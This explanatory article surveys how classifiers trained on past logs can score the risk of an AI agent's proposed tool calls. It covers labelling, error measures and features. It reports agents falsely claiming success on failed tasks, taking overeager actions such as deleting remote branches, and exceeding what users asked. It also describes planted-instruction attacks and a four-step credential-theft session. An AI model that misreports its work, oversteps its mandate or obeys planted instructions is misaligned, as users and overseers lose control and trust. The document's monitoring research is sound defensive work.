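# Predicting the risk of an AI agent's proposed actions with classifiers trained on past logs

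## What the classifier predicts and how its errors are counted

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a person's request by operating other software, for example to send emails, pay bills, edit files or run commands. Some of these actions do harm. The agent may pay a fraudster, delete the wrong directory or post a private document in public, and often nobody can undo it. One way to reduce this harm is to estimate how likely each action is to be harmful before it runs, and use the estimate to decide whether to run the action, hold it for a person to review or block it. A classifier trained on records of the agent's earlier actions can supply the estimate.

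### Agents, tool calls and logs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model, a system prompt that sets its role, a set of tools described in plain language, and ordinary program code that passes messages between the model and the tools. The model itself only produces text. To act, it issues a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. A call to an email tool, for example, might include a recipient, a subject and a body. Developers can write their own tools, and OpenAI's developer documentation describes functions through which a model calls the developer's code with typed arguments. Some tools only read, such as by fetching the inbox or opening a file, while others change something outside the agent. The paper's checking system, also called Agent-Sentry, scores only calls to tools that make such changes. A *proposed action*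 is a tool call that the agent has issued but that has not yet run.

The log is the stored record of past requests, tool calls, results and approvals. Agent frameworks write their logs in different formats, which *HazardAuditor* (2026) converts to a common form with four kinds of entry: user messages, agent responses, tool calls with name and arguments, and results from the environment. Agent-Sentry's log also records where each argument came from, such as the user's prompt or the output of an earlier tool. This information is valuable, but the agent reports it and may report it wrongly.

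The classifier runs after the agent issues a call and before the call is executed. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as a function, *y* = *f*(*a*, *H*, *u*, *T*), where *a* is the proposed action, *H* the history of earlier actions and their results, *u* the user's request, *T* the descriptions of the available tools, and *y* the verdict on safety. The inputs do not include the result of the proposed action because it does not exist yet. Logs contain the results of past actions, which help people decide which actions did harm, but a classifier that used an action's own result as an input would lack that input when judging a new action.

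Developers disagree about how much of the remaining context to pass on. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments, the tool's declared format and notes on its effects. The check in Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, receives only user messages and tool calls, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company removes tool outputs because they may contain hostile instructions, and the agent's own prose because it might persuade the checker to approve an action. When Anthropic restored the missing text, performance on its test set of overeager actions dropped.

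### Probability of harm and severity of harm

The classifier is meant to estimate P(harmful | action, context), the share of similar actions in similar circumstances that prove harmful. In supervised learning, someone labels each past action in the log "harmful" or "harmless", and a training program adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit the labels as well as they can. Given a new action, the classifier then returns a risk score between 0 and 1. A higher score means more danger, but a score of 0.3 does not necessarily mean that 30% of such actions do harm. Making the scores match actual rates of harm takes a further step, called calibration.

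A classifier can memorise the examples it is trained on, so its success on them is little evidence that it will classify new ones correctly. Developers therefore train on one part of the labelled log, the training set, and count errors on another, the test set. Mou and colleagues trained their guard model on recorded runs from one collection and from three domains of a second. They tested it on the second collection's other seven domains and on two collections not used in training.

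Training also cannot make up for information missing from the inputs. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *NEXUS* with AgentHarm, a benchmark that contains paired harmful and benign requests. Both requests in a pair often call for the same tools, so a monitor that examined only the structure of the agent's plan had little information to distinguish them.

The risk of an action depends on how severe the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of sending a routine memo to the wrong colleague and a 1% chance of wiping a production database. If the operator puts the damage at 10 for the memo and 10,000 for the database, the expected losses are 3 and 100, so the less likely harm deserves far more attention. A label of "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't capture this difference, so severity has to be assessed separately. Hossain and colleagues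 use hand-written rules to grade each violation from low to critical, and a separate learned score to estimate how likely the plan is to be unsafe. If there is exactly one critical violation, the system uses the learned score to decide whether to block the plan or ask the user.

In this field, "risk" can mean how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses "tool risk" to mean the likely consequence of a call, sorted into tiers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a scale of harm severity from 0 (a reversible local change, such as overwriting a scratch file) through 7 (deleting rows from a production database) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company), and a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

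### Trained classifiers, written rules and LLM judges

Hand-written rules and LLM judges do the same job without training on the operator's log. A rule such as "ask before any payment to a new account" is easy to audit and works from the first day, but it covers only what its writer thought of. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the proposed action with instructions on what to forbid. It can take into account what the user asked for, but its answers are slower and less repeatable. Sequeira and colleagues compared all three approaches on 5,380 recorded agent runs, some of them hijacked by instructions planted in the data the agent read. Their trained classifier used boosted trees, which are many small decision trees added in sequence, each correcting the errors of the sum so far. When the trees made the first decision and an LLM judge decided the doubtful remainder (3.1%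 of actions), the system let 96.4% of benign runs through and stopped 96.8% of attacks. When rules replaced the trees, it let 89.3% through and stopped 95.3%, and the judge decided ten times as many actions. The judge alone reached 98.0% and 95.4% with a carefully tuned prompt, but only 82.0% and 75.5% with a plain one. It also took about 1.2 seconds per call, while the trees and a simple list of trusted values together took less than 10 milliseconds per run. The trees' advantage over rules depended on the amount of data. On a smaller collection with only 126 benign runs, the version with rules let 87.1% of them through and the version with trees 69.1%.

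The word "classifier" can refer to different approaches in different products. Anthropic uses it for the check in Claude Code, which is an LLM judge, meaning a prompted model that evaluates actions not already allowed by fixed rules.

Decision models, available since September 2026, are an alternative that needs no training on the operator's log. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of typed questions, and returns a probability for every answer without writing any text. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 22 of them on synthetic tool calls for a product of his own company. The best had high recall when the written rules came with examples and counterexamples. It is less clear that such models make training unnecessary. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced published methods with one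 decision model, Jev, on general text tasks. Where the original method had trained on the task's own labels, Jev with a prompt alone matched it on 4 of 38 test sets. Jev fell short most often because the people who labelled the data had followed conventions that the names of the labels did not reveal. The tasks did not include agent actions, but the same problem would apply to them. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, also treat the trained classifier as the standard choice where labels exist. An operator with a long log already has labels or can add them.

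### An invented log

The example below uses an invented log of 100,000 actions, 1,000 of which did harm, to define the measures of error. The log sorts actions by whether an argument came from untrusted text, meaning text that an outsider could have written (such as an incoming email or a web page), and by whether the tool's effect is reversible. Both facts are available before an action runs.

| Group in the invented log | Actions | Harmful | Share harmful |
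|---|---|---|---|
| A: argument from untrusted text, irreversible tool | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| B: argument from untrusted text, reversible tool | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% |
| C: all others | 90,000 | 200 | 0.2% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

A payment to an account number found in an email belongs in group A. Most such payments are legitimate because people ask agents to pay bills that arrive by email, so even in group A, 70% of the actions are harmless. Group C includes some harmful actions because agents can make mistakes without an outsider's influence. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and it began deleting branches on the remote server.

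The last column is a crude classifier, in which each action's risk score is the frequency of harm in its group (0.30, 0.025 or 0.002). A real evaluation would calculate these frequencies from a training set and count errors on a separate test set, but this example uses the same invented log for both to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the operator flags every action in groups A and B for review and lets those in group C run. Counting the actions by whether they were flagged and whether they were harmful gives a table called the confusion matrix.

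| Invented log | Flagged (A and B) | Not flagged (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 true positives | 200 false negatives | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,200 false positives | 89,800 true negatives | 99,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all actions that are harmful | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% |
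| Recall | share of harmful actions that are flagged | 800 / 1,000 = 80% |
| Precision | share of flagged actions that are harmful | 800 / 10,000 = 8% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless actions that are flagged | 9,200 / 99,000 = 9.3% |

Recall matters to anyone worried about damage, and here the classifier misses one harmful action in five. Low precision adds to the reviewer's work, since 92 of every 100 flagged actions are false alarms. Flagging group A alone would raise precision to 30% and cut the false-positive rate to 1.4%, but recall would drop to 60%. Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.15 for the wider flag and 0.40 for the narrower one.

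Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when harm is rare. Flagging nothing is right 99% of the time but catches no harm, while flagging A and B is right 90.6% of the time. *Beyond the Black Box* reports a real example of this problem. Its classifier used the internal state of a language model to predict the risk tier of the next tool call, and reached 90.3% accuracy on 987 held-out rows. Most rows were low-risk, and they accounted for 818 of the correct predictions. The classifier did much worse on the medium-risk tier, where it correctly identified only 24 rows.

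### Ranking, and figures from real systems

Unlike the measures so far, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where the operator sets the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the invented log, a harmful action in group A scores above every harmless action in B and C and ties with those in A, which gives 0.993. The figure is 0.946 for a harmful action in B and 0.454 for one in C, which at best ties. Weighting these figures by the 600, 200 and 200 harmful actions in the three groups gives an AUROC of 0.88.

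In *SENTRY*, Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues (2026) at Royal Bank of Canada used real data to study a related problem. They trained boosted trees on the bank's past IT changes, such as software deployments and security patches, to predict which new ones would cause major incidents. They had ruled out scoring by an LLM because the same input could get a different score an hour later, which no auditor would accept. On a test set of 203 changes, their model caught 22 of the 35 that caused major incidents and raised 18 false alarms among the other 168. Its recall was 63%, its precision 55%, its false-positive rate 11% and its AUROC 0.87. The precision is seven times that of the invented log at a similar AUROC, mostly because 17% of the test changes were harmful, compared with 1% in the invented log. The 17% came from how the team sampled its data, not from the bank's daily traffic.

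Published figures for agents often omit precision, the share of blocked actions that should have been blocked. Anthropic reports that its judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, so its recall was 83%. Precision cannot be calculated from these figures because the harmful actions and the ordinary traffic are separate samples, which leaves the prevalence of harmful actions unknown. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) analyses a benchmark in which 270 of 9,017 agent decisions, about 3%, were failures of execution or protocol, though not all of them would count as harm.

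False-positive rates per rule, per action and per run are not directly comparable. Beno's best-known model, Jev 1.14, had a false-positive rate of 0.83% per rule when the rules came with examples. But it checked each action against 23 rules, and 12 of 252 harmless actions (4.8%) triggered at least one. Sequeira and colleagues count whole runs, and a run is a false positive if even one action in it is wrongly blocked.

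### The order of the work

To build such a classifier, an operator first labels the past actions in the log. Every later number depends on how "harmful" is defined in this step. The operator then describes each action by features that exist before it runs, such as the two facts used to group actions in the invented log. After training the classifier, the operator chooses thresholds, which are the scores at which an action is sent to a person or blocked instead of running freely. The operator tests the classifier and thresholds together on actions not used to build them. The classifier needs maintenance once it is in use, because agents gain new tools and users make new requests, so the old log gradually becomes less like the actions being scored.

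## Labelling past actions as harmful or harmless

Agent logs usually don't mark which actions were harmful, so the operator has to label them using other evidence, such as incident reports, staged attacks, users' approvals and refusals, the agent's own report of success, or the judgement of annotators who read the log. Each of these measures something slightly different from harm, and a classifier trained on the labels learns to predict that instead.

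### Incidents and staged attacks

Incident reports are the most direct evidence, because somebody saw the damage or stopped it just in time. Royal Bank of Canada could train on this kind of label because it knew which IT changes had led to major incidents. Operators of agents seldom have many such cases. Anthropic, for example, tested its judge on 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. A case is collected only if the agent attempts something dangerous in a real session and somebody notices, records and labels it. Unnoticed harm is therefore missing, and there is no record of what an action would have done if a person or filter blocked it.

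The labels also depend on how an operator finds incidents. To compare manual with automatic approval, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Such actions appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions with automatic approval. Both rates cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, and they leave out any kind of harm that the pipeline fails to flag.

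Staged attacks make up for the shortage of real cases. A researcher plants an instruction, such as one to send a file to a specific address, in an email or web page that the agent will read. If the agent sends the file there, the call can be labelled harmful without anyone having to judge it. In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) generated 7,308 tasks with known malicious goals and ran an agent on such tasks to obtain training data.

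An attack can fail, so its presence alone doesn't justify a "harmful" label. The agent may never read the planted text. *Ajar* (2026), which tests defences for agents, therefore puts a marker string wherever an attacker could plant text and keeps only the places whose marker reaches the agent. The agent may also read the planted instruction and refuse to follow it, and Feng and colleagues keep these sessions too, as examples of the same threat without the harm.

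Staged attacks cover few of the agent's ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong branches. They can also be cruder or more hostile than real traffic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for Anthropic. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. The proportion of attacks in a staged dataset is also arbitrary. ATBench, a benchmark of recorded agent sessions, contains 250 unsafe and 250 safe sessions, so a classifier trained on it would learn nothing about how rare harm is in practice.

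### Approvals and refusals as labels

Many agents ask the user for permission before they act, so a log may already contain thousands of decisions. An operator could label approved actions harmless and refused ones harmful without further labelling work. However, users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of them, and in August 2026 put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans presented for approval. Most prompts concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless.

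Anthropic tested this directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved the command. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The company also reports that 800 commands got past only the tester and 6 got past only the classifier. By subtraction, 110 got past both and 137 were blocked by both.

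| Dangerous commands in the tester study | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An operator who treated these approvals as labels would mark 910 of the dangerous commands (86%) as harmless. The labels would also depend on when in a session a command appeared, because testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The study is limited because the testers had no code of their own at stake, each contributed a single decision, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Developers might look harder at a command aimed at their own production server.

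If users refused 3% of the 100,000 actions in the invented log, including 13.6% of the harmful ones, 136 of the 3,000 refusals would be of harmful actions. About 95% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong, and 864 harmful actions would be labelled harmless. This estimate is rough because it combines rates from two different groups of people.

Some actions are approved without a person considering them. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. A log that records only "allowed" doesn't distinguish these actions from ones that a person considered and approved.

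In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people to study how software practitioners handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure. Refusals are also ambiguous. One interviewee preferred to do even justified deletions personally, and 23.4% of respondents would never let an agent delete anything, so using their refusals as labels would mark many harmless deletions as harmful.

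Users also approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants explicitly approved most of the overreach. Overreach is not always harmful, so an operator who wants to prevent it needs a separate label for actions the user did not authorise.

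### Predicting what the user would allow

Approvals are better suited to predicting the user's next choice. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether an assistant could share their data with a tool in different situations. For training and testing, they kept only firm choices ("always share" or "never share"), which left 7,563 decisions by 181 people. Their model combines an LLM, which receives the user's earlier choices, with a program that finds users who chose similarly.

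The model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. Because 5,244 of the decisions were permissions, a program that always predicted "share" would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any record of the user's earlier choices, the model did slightly worse, at 66.9%. Choices from one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. On the 26% of decisions where it was most confident, its accuracy was 94.4%.

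People evidently choose consistently enough for a program to learn their habits, but those habits can be unsafe. Wu and colleagues had determined in advance which data each task needed. When participants wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. They also withheld social security numbers in 46% of cases, although tasks often require them. A perfect model of their preferences would reproduce both errors. Participants also split almost evenly over whether to share account credentials. A model of individual preferences can accommodate this disagreement, but a classifier of harm would receive contradictory labels for nearly identical actions.

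The difference between preference and harm caused a practical problem when *Ajar* tested this permission model on AgentDojo. This benchmark gives agents everyday tasks, such as email and banking, and plants attacks in the data they read. It has no users, so it has no history of their choices. In one of two configurations, *Ajar* built a substitute history from the benchmark's correct answers for other tasks. These were far better examples than real approvals would have been, so the model's score in that configuration is little evidence of what it could learn from a real log.

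### The agent's own report of success

Agents usually end a session by reporting whether they completed the task, but a report of success doesn't guarantee that nothing went wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such reports with what had happened, partly with data from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a program checks whether the final database matches the task's requirements. In 45–48% of failed airline and retail sessions, the agent claimed to have done something, such as issuing a refund, that it had not done.

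In the benchmark's telecom sessions, where a simulated user could check the result, the figure was only 3%. Independent checks may have discouraged false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one such domain and 15 cases. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, agents reported success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed sessions where they recorded a verdict. This excludes two agent designs that always record success on completion, whatever the outcome, which makes their reports useless as labels.

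The errors in agents' reports of their own success also depend on the model. Among failures on tau2-bench, the share in which the agent falsely claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A classifier trained on these reports would partly learn which models report their failures.

Asking another model to check an agent's claim of success helps little. Advani tried five LLM judges with several prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at distinguishing false claims of success from true ones. When the judges had to distinguish false claims from honest admissions of failure, AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because they treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. It is safer to base this label on the state of the database than on any text about it.

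Even a true report of success doesn't show that an agent's actions were harmless, because an agent can complete a task by improper means. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27–78% of the sessions that an earlier version of the benchmark counted as successes. Conversely, an agent that fails to change a booking and reports the failure may have done no damage.

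### Annotation by people and language models

Annotators can consider an action's result and everything that happened later, but their labels depend heavily on the exact question they answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a chat dataset in which annotators had marked the safer of two answers. GPT-4o-mini later judged 82.2% of those "safer" answers unsafe. Similarly, if an operator asked annotators which of two harmful actions was riskier, the one they marked as less risky would still be harmful.

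People who label actions need practice as well as clear questions. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, even researchers produced noisy labels at first. Worked examples then showed them when to count a possible future danger and when to abstain.

Labelling with language models is cheaper, but when harm is rare, their false alarms can outnumber the harmful actions. *SafePred* (2026) used four automatic checkers to label every step of recorded sessions from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents. Their accuracy ranged from 78.9% to 90.6%, and the lowest false-positive rate was 2.5%. At that rate, a checker would mark 2,475 of the 99,000 harmless actions in the invented log as harmful, more than twice the number of actions that really were harmful.

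*DreamGuard* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to propose labels for individual steps where a benchmark lacked reliable ones. Two people reviewed the proposed labels independently, and the team then settled disagreements. This takes more work than automatic labelling, and reviewers who see the model's answer first may be inclined to accept it.

### Labelling one action or a whole session

A session is one run of the agent from the user's request to its final reply. *AgentDoG* (2026) labels a session unsafe if unsafe behaviour appears at any point, and safe if the agent recognises a risk and handles it properly. Labelling a whole session is often easier than labelling each action, because the annotator doesn't have to decide where the harm began.

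Feng and colleagues describe a session in which four reasonable-looking requests add up to the theft of credentials:

1. The user asks for a list of configuration files that may contain secrets, supposedly for a security audit.
2. The user asks for a script that reads those files and the private keys on the machine, to check whether the keys are outdated.
3. The user asks the agent to encode the contents, so that no characters get corrupted in transfer.
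4. The user asks the agent to upload the result to a "compliance" address, which belongs to the attacker, and to delete the local log.

The session is clearly unsafe, but a classifier that scores proposed actions needs a label for each step. If the operator copies the session's label to all four actions when only the upload does harm, three labels are wrong, and the classifier may learn to flag every listing of configuration files. If the operator labels only the upload as harmful, the classifier may learn nothing about the steps that prepared for it.

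*DreamGuard* resolves this with a written rule that defines the "first hazard step" as the earliest proposed action whose execution would cause a concrete hazard. An action that merely looks sensitive doesn't qualify. In the credentials case, the first hazard step seems to be the upload, though an annotator could argue that it is the script that reads the private keys. If a session's record is too unclear to locate the step, *DreamGuard* keeps the session's label but excludes the session from its timing measures.

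Session labels work well for a monitor that judges whole sessions. In *BraveGuard*, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on such labels. These models averaged 82.4% accuracy on AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful computer use, compared with 38.8% for existing guard models. But one of them scored only 57.8% on R-Judge, which has its own annotation conventions. The same model scored 86.4% on ATBench, whose record format also differed from the training data, so format alone probably doesn't explain the low score on R-Judge. Different definitions of what counts as unsafe may be part of the reason. *BraveGuard* doesn't report who or what assigned its training labels, or how often annotators agreed.

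### How wrong labels affect the invented log

Suppose an annotator labels all 100,000 actions in the invented log, recognising 80% of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly marking 1% of the 99,000 harmless ones as harmful. The annotator then labels 800 harmful actions and 990 harmless ones as "harmful", so only 45% of the "harmful" labels are correct, even though 98.8% of all the labels are. If the error rates are the same in every group, the labels are distributed as follows.

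| Group in the invented log | Actions | Truly harmful | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted argument, irreversible tool | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 494 (24.7%) |
| B: untrusted argument, reversible tool | 8,000 | 200 (2.5%) | 238 (3.0%) |
| C: all others | 90,000 | 200 (0.2%) | 1,058 (1.2%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 1,790 (1.8%) |

Group C now looks five times as dangerous as it is, and most of the "harmful" labels are there. Still, the groups remain in the right order. If *p* is the true share of harmful actions in a group, the share labelled harmful is

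*q* = 0.80*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.01 + 0.79*p*,

which always rises with *p*. Errors of this kind are random in the sense that, among harmful actions, each is equally likely to get the wrong label, and the same holds among harmless ones. They do most damage in a small log. With 1,000 actions in the same proportions, group B would contain only two or three "harmful" labels, and by chance it would look safer than group C about one time in six. With 100,000 actions, such a reversal is extremely unlikely. More data therefore makes the ranking reliable, although the scores stay distorted until the operator corrects them with the formula.

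Systematic errors follow a pattern in the actions. Suppose the annotator cannot tell fraudulent invoices from genuine ones, and so recognises only 5% of the harmful actions in group A but labels everything else correctly. Group A then has 30 "harmful" labels among 2,000 actions, or 1.5%, and appears safer than group B at 2.5%. A log ten times as long would still give 1.5% for group A, so the classifier would become more certain of the wrong ranking. Tired approvers and agents that falsely report success can also produce systematic errors, because their mistakes depend on the length of the session or the model in use.

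### Harm that appears late

Operators discover some harm only after they have labelled the log. For example, an agent may pay a fraudster, and nobody notices until the real supplier complains weeks later. Coding agents can also cause delayed harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which uses an LLM to approve or block commands, instructs it to check whether a command sets up behaviour that will run during a later install, build, commit or startup. The LLM also receives a report of the command's effects, with a warning that a command may be unsafe even if the report shows no network or credential effects.

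If a quarter of the harm in the invented log is discovered after the labelling window, 250 harmful actions are labelled harmless in the training data. The apparent prevalence of harm falls from 1% to 0.75%. If the delay is equally common in all groups, group A's rate falls from 30% to 22.5% and the order of the groups stays the same. But if all 250 cases are payments in group A, its rate falls to 17.5% while the other groups' rates don't change. The same labels also distort testing, because a correct flag on any of the 250 counts as a false positive.

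A second annotator can't correct a label if the evidence of harm doesn't exist yet. Operators can wait longer before labelling, or treat recent actions as unlabelled instead of harmless. They can also record when each past harm came to light and use the delays to adjust later estimates. If 75% of known harm surfaced within the waiting period, dividing the observed rate by 0.75 gives an estimate of the full rate. This assumes that new kinds of harm surface as quickly as old ones did, and that harm from the oldest actions has had time to surface. Waiting also delays labels for the newest actions, which most resemble those the agent will propose next.

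### Finding and correcting wrong labels

Double annotation means that two people label the same actions without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two annotators of the invented log both have the error rates above and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 97.7% of actions, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Both mark nearly everything harmless, so they would agree on 96.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

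κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.9772 − 0.9648) / (1 − 0.9648) = 0.35.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Although kappa is low here, the second set of labels is very useful. The annotators disagree on about 2,280 actions, and if a third person decides all of these correctly, the final labels identify 960 of the 1,000 harmful actions with only about 10 false alarms.

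The improvement depends on the annotators making independent mistakes. If the same invoices fooled both annotators, they would agree on the wrong label and the third person would never see those actions. Kappa measures only how consistently the annotators label, so two annotators who made exactly the same mistakes would have a kappa of 1, even though only 45% of their "harmful" labels would be correct.

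Advani used a similar check on agent data. The study's labels for false success came partly from word patterns in the agent's closing message, and 91.5% of them matched human labels in a manual review of 200 failed sessions. Advani reports a kappa of 0.86, though the formula gives about 0.83 for that level of agreement if the sample is split evenly between two labels. GPT-5's labels matched the human labels in only 83.5% of cases, so simple patterns did better than a language model.

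Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, uses a classifier to find labels that may be wrong. The operator divides the log into parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the others. The cut-off for each label is the average risk score of the actions that carry it. An action labelled harmless is suspect if its score is above the cut-off for "harmful", and an action labelled harmful is suspect if its score is below the cut-off for "harmless". The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and it works best when the classifier separates the classes well.

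In the invented log, a classifier whose only input is which of the three groups an action belongs to does not separate wrong labels from correct ones well. Trained on the noisy labels, it gives every action in group A a score of 0.247, above the cut-off of 0.079. This makes all 1,506 "harmless" labels in that group suspect, though only 120 are wrong. In group C, all 1,058 "harmful" labels are suspect, and 898 are wrong. If the operator deleted the suspect labels automatically, every remaining label in group A would be "harmful". A person who instead checked all 2,564 suspect labels would find 1,018 of the log's 1,190 wrong labels while reviewing less than 3% of the actions.

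A noise-corrected loss changes the training and leaves the labels as they are. The loss is the penalty for a mismatch between the classifier's output and the label, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce it. One version converts the classifier's estimated probability of harm, *p*, into the expected share of "harmful" labels, 0.01 + 0.79*p*, and compares that with the labels. The classifier then learns the true rates. For group A, this is equivalent to correcting the share of "harmful" labels from 0.247 to (0.247 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 0.30.

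This calculation works only if the operator knows the annotator's error rates and those rates are the same for all kinds of action. Where harm is rare, even a small mistake in the assumed rates matters. For example, if the annotator wrongly marks 0.8% of harmless actions as harmful and the operator assumes 1%, the calculation gives group C a negative rate of harm. To measure a false-positive rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the operator would need to recheck roughly 10,000 harmless actions.

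There is little evidence for either method on agent logs. Researchers have developed and tested such remedies mainly on other data. *Loss Knows Best* (2026), for example, describes a related method that tracks the loss on examples during training to look for annotation errors in video. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) does address agents. Positive-unlabeled learning treats the labels of one class as reliable and everything else as unlabelled. Here the reliable class is "safe", because a cautious monitor's confident "safe" verdicts are fairly reliable, while the sessions it flags are a mixture of real dangers and false alarms.

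The usual form of this method assumes that the trusted examples are a random sample of their class. The sessions a monitor marks "safe" are not a random sample of safe sessions, because they leave out those it wrongly flags. The paper warns that a classifier trained directly on the monitor's verdicts may reproduce its errors. An operator who replaces an old filter with a classifier trained on the filter's verdicts runs the same risk, and needs people to label some of both the flagged and the unflagged actions.

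## Turning a proposed action into features

Decision trees and most other classifiers take a fixed-length list of numbers as input, so the operator has to convert every logged action into such a list before training. Each number is a feature, such as the action's position in the session or whether its effect is reversible.

### An invented payment as a row of numbers

The following record from the invented log belongs to group A because the payment is irreversible and its account number comes from an email.

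1. The user asks the agent to pay the Northgate Water bill that arrived this morning.
2. The agent calls `search_inbox` and receives a list of two emails.
3. The agent calls `read_email` and receives a bill for 184.50. The email uses the word "invoice" twice, and its third paragraph gives an account number and explains that the company's bank details have changed.
4. The agent proposes a call to `send_payment` with four arguments: payee, account number, amount and reference.

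If this agent has five tools and the user lets it spend up to 500 without asking, the invented record could become the following 16 numbers.

| Family | Feature | Value in the invented record |
|---|---|---|
| Tool identity | one number each for `search_inbox`, `read_email`, `send_email`, `send_payment`, `delete_file` | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Position and preceding calls | place of the call in the session | 3 |
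| | number of earlier calls that changed something | 0 |
| | previous call returned untrusted text (1 = yes) | 1 |
| Origin of arguments | share of arguments that appear in the user's request | 0.25 |
| | share that appear only in untrusted text | 0.75 |
| | account number appears only in untrusted text (1 = yes) | 1 |
| Reversibility | from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible) | 0 |
| Permissions | amount divided by the user's limit | 0.369 |
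| | user had saved this account as a payee (1 = yes) | 0 |
| Text | occurrences of "invoice" and "changed" in the email | 2, 1 |

One-hot encoding represents the tool as five numbers, with a 1 for the tool the action uses and a 0 for each of the other four. Numbering the tools from 1 to 5 would take less space, but many classifiers would then treat `send_payment` (4) as twice `read_email` (2).

The three groups in the invented log are defined only by the origin of the arguments and reversibility, so these features can't distinguish the 600 harmful actions in group A from the 1,400 harmless ones. Another feature helps if it separates them. Suppose half of the 2,000 actions in group A involve a recipient or account that the user had already saved, and only 40 of these are harmful. The rate of harm would then be 4% in that half and 56% in the other.

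### What the features capture and what they cost

Every log contains the names and order of the tool calls, so features for tool identity and position take almost no work to extract. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) compared sets of such features on the 12,536 synthetic agent sessions that Pinjari and Saint-Germain published in *AgentDrift* (2026). In some of these sessions, the agent obeys an instruction planted in the data it reads. They used logistic regression, which converts a sum of the features, multiplied by learned weights, into a score between 0 and 1. Counts of each tool's calls gave an AUROC of 0.777. Ten features that describe behaviour without naming tools, such as the number of calls and immediate repeats, gave 0.830. Both sets together gave 0.879.

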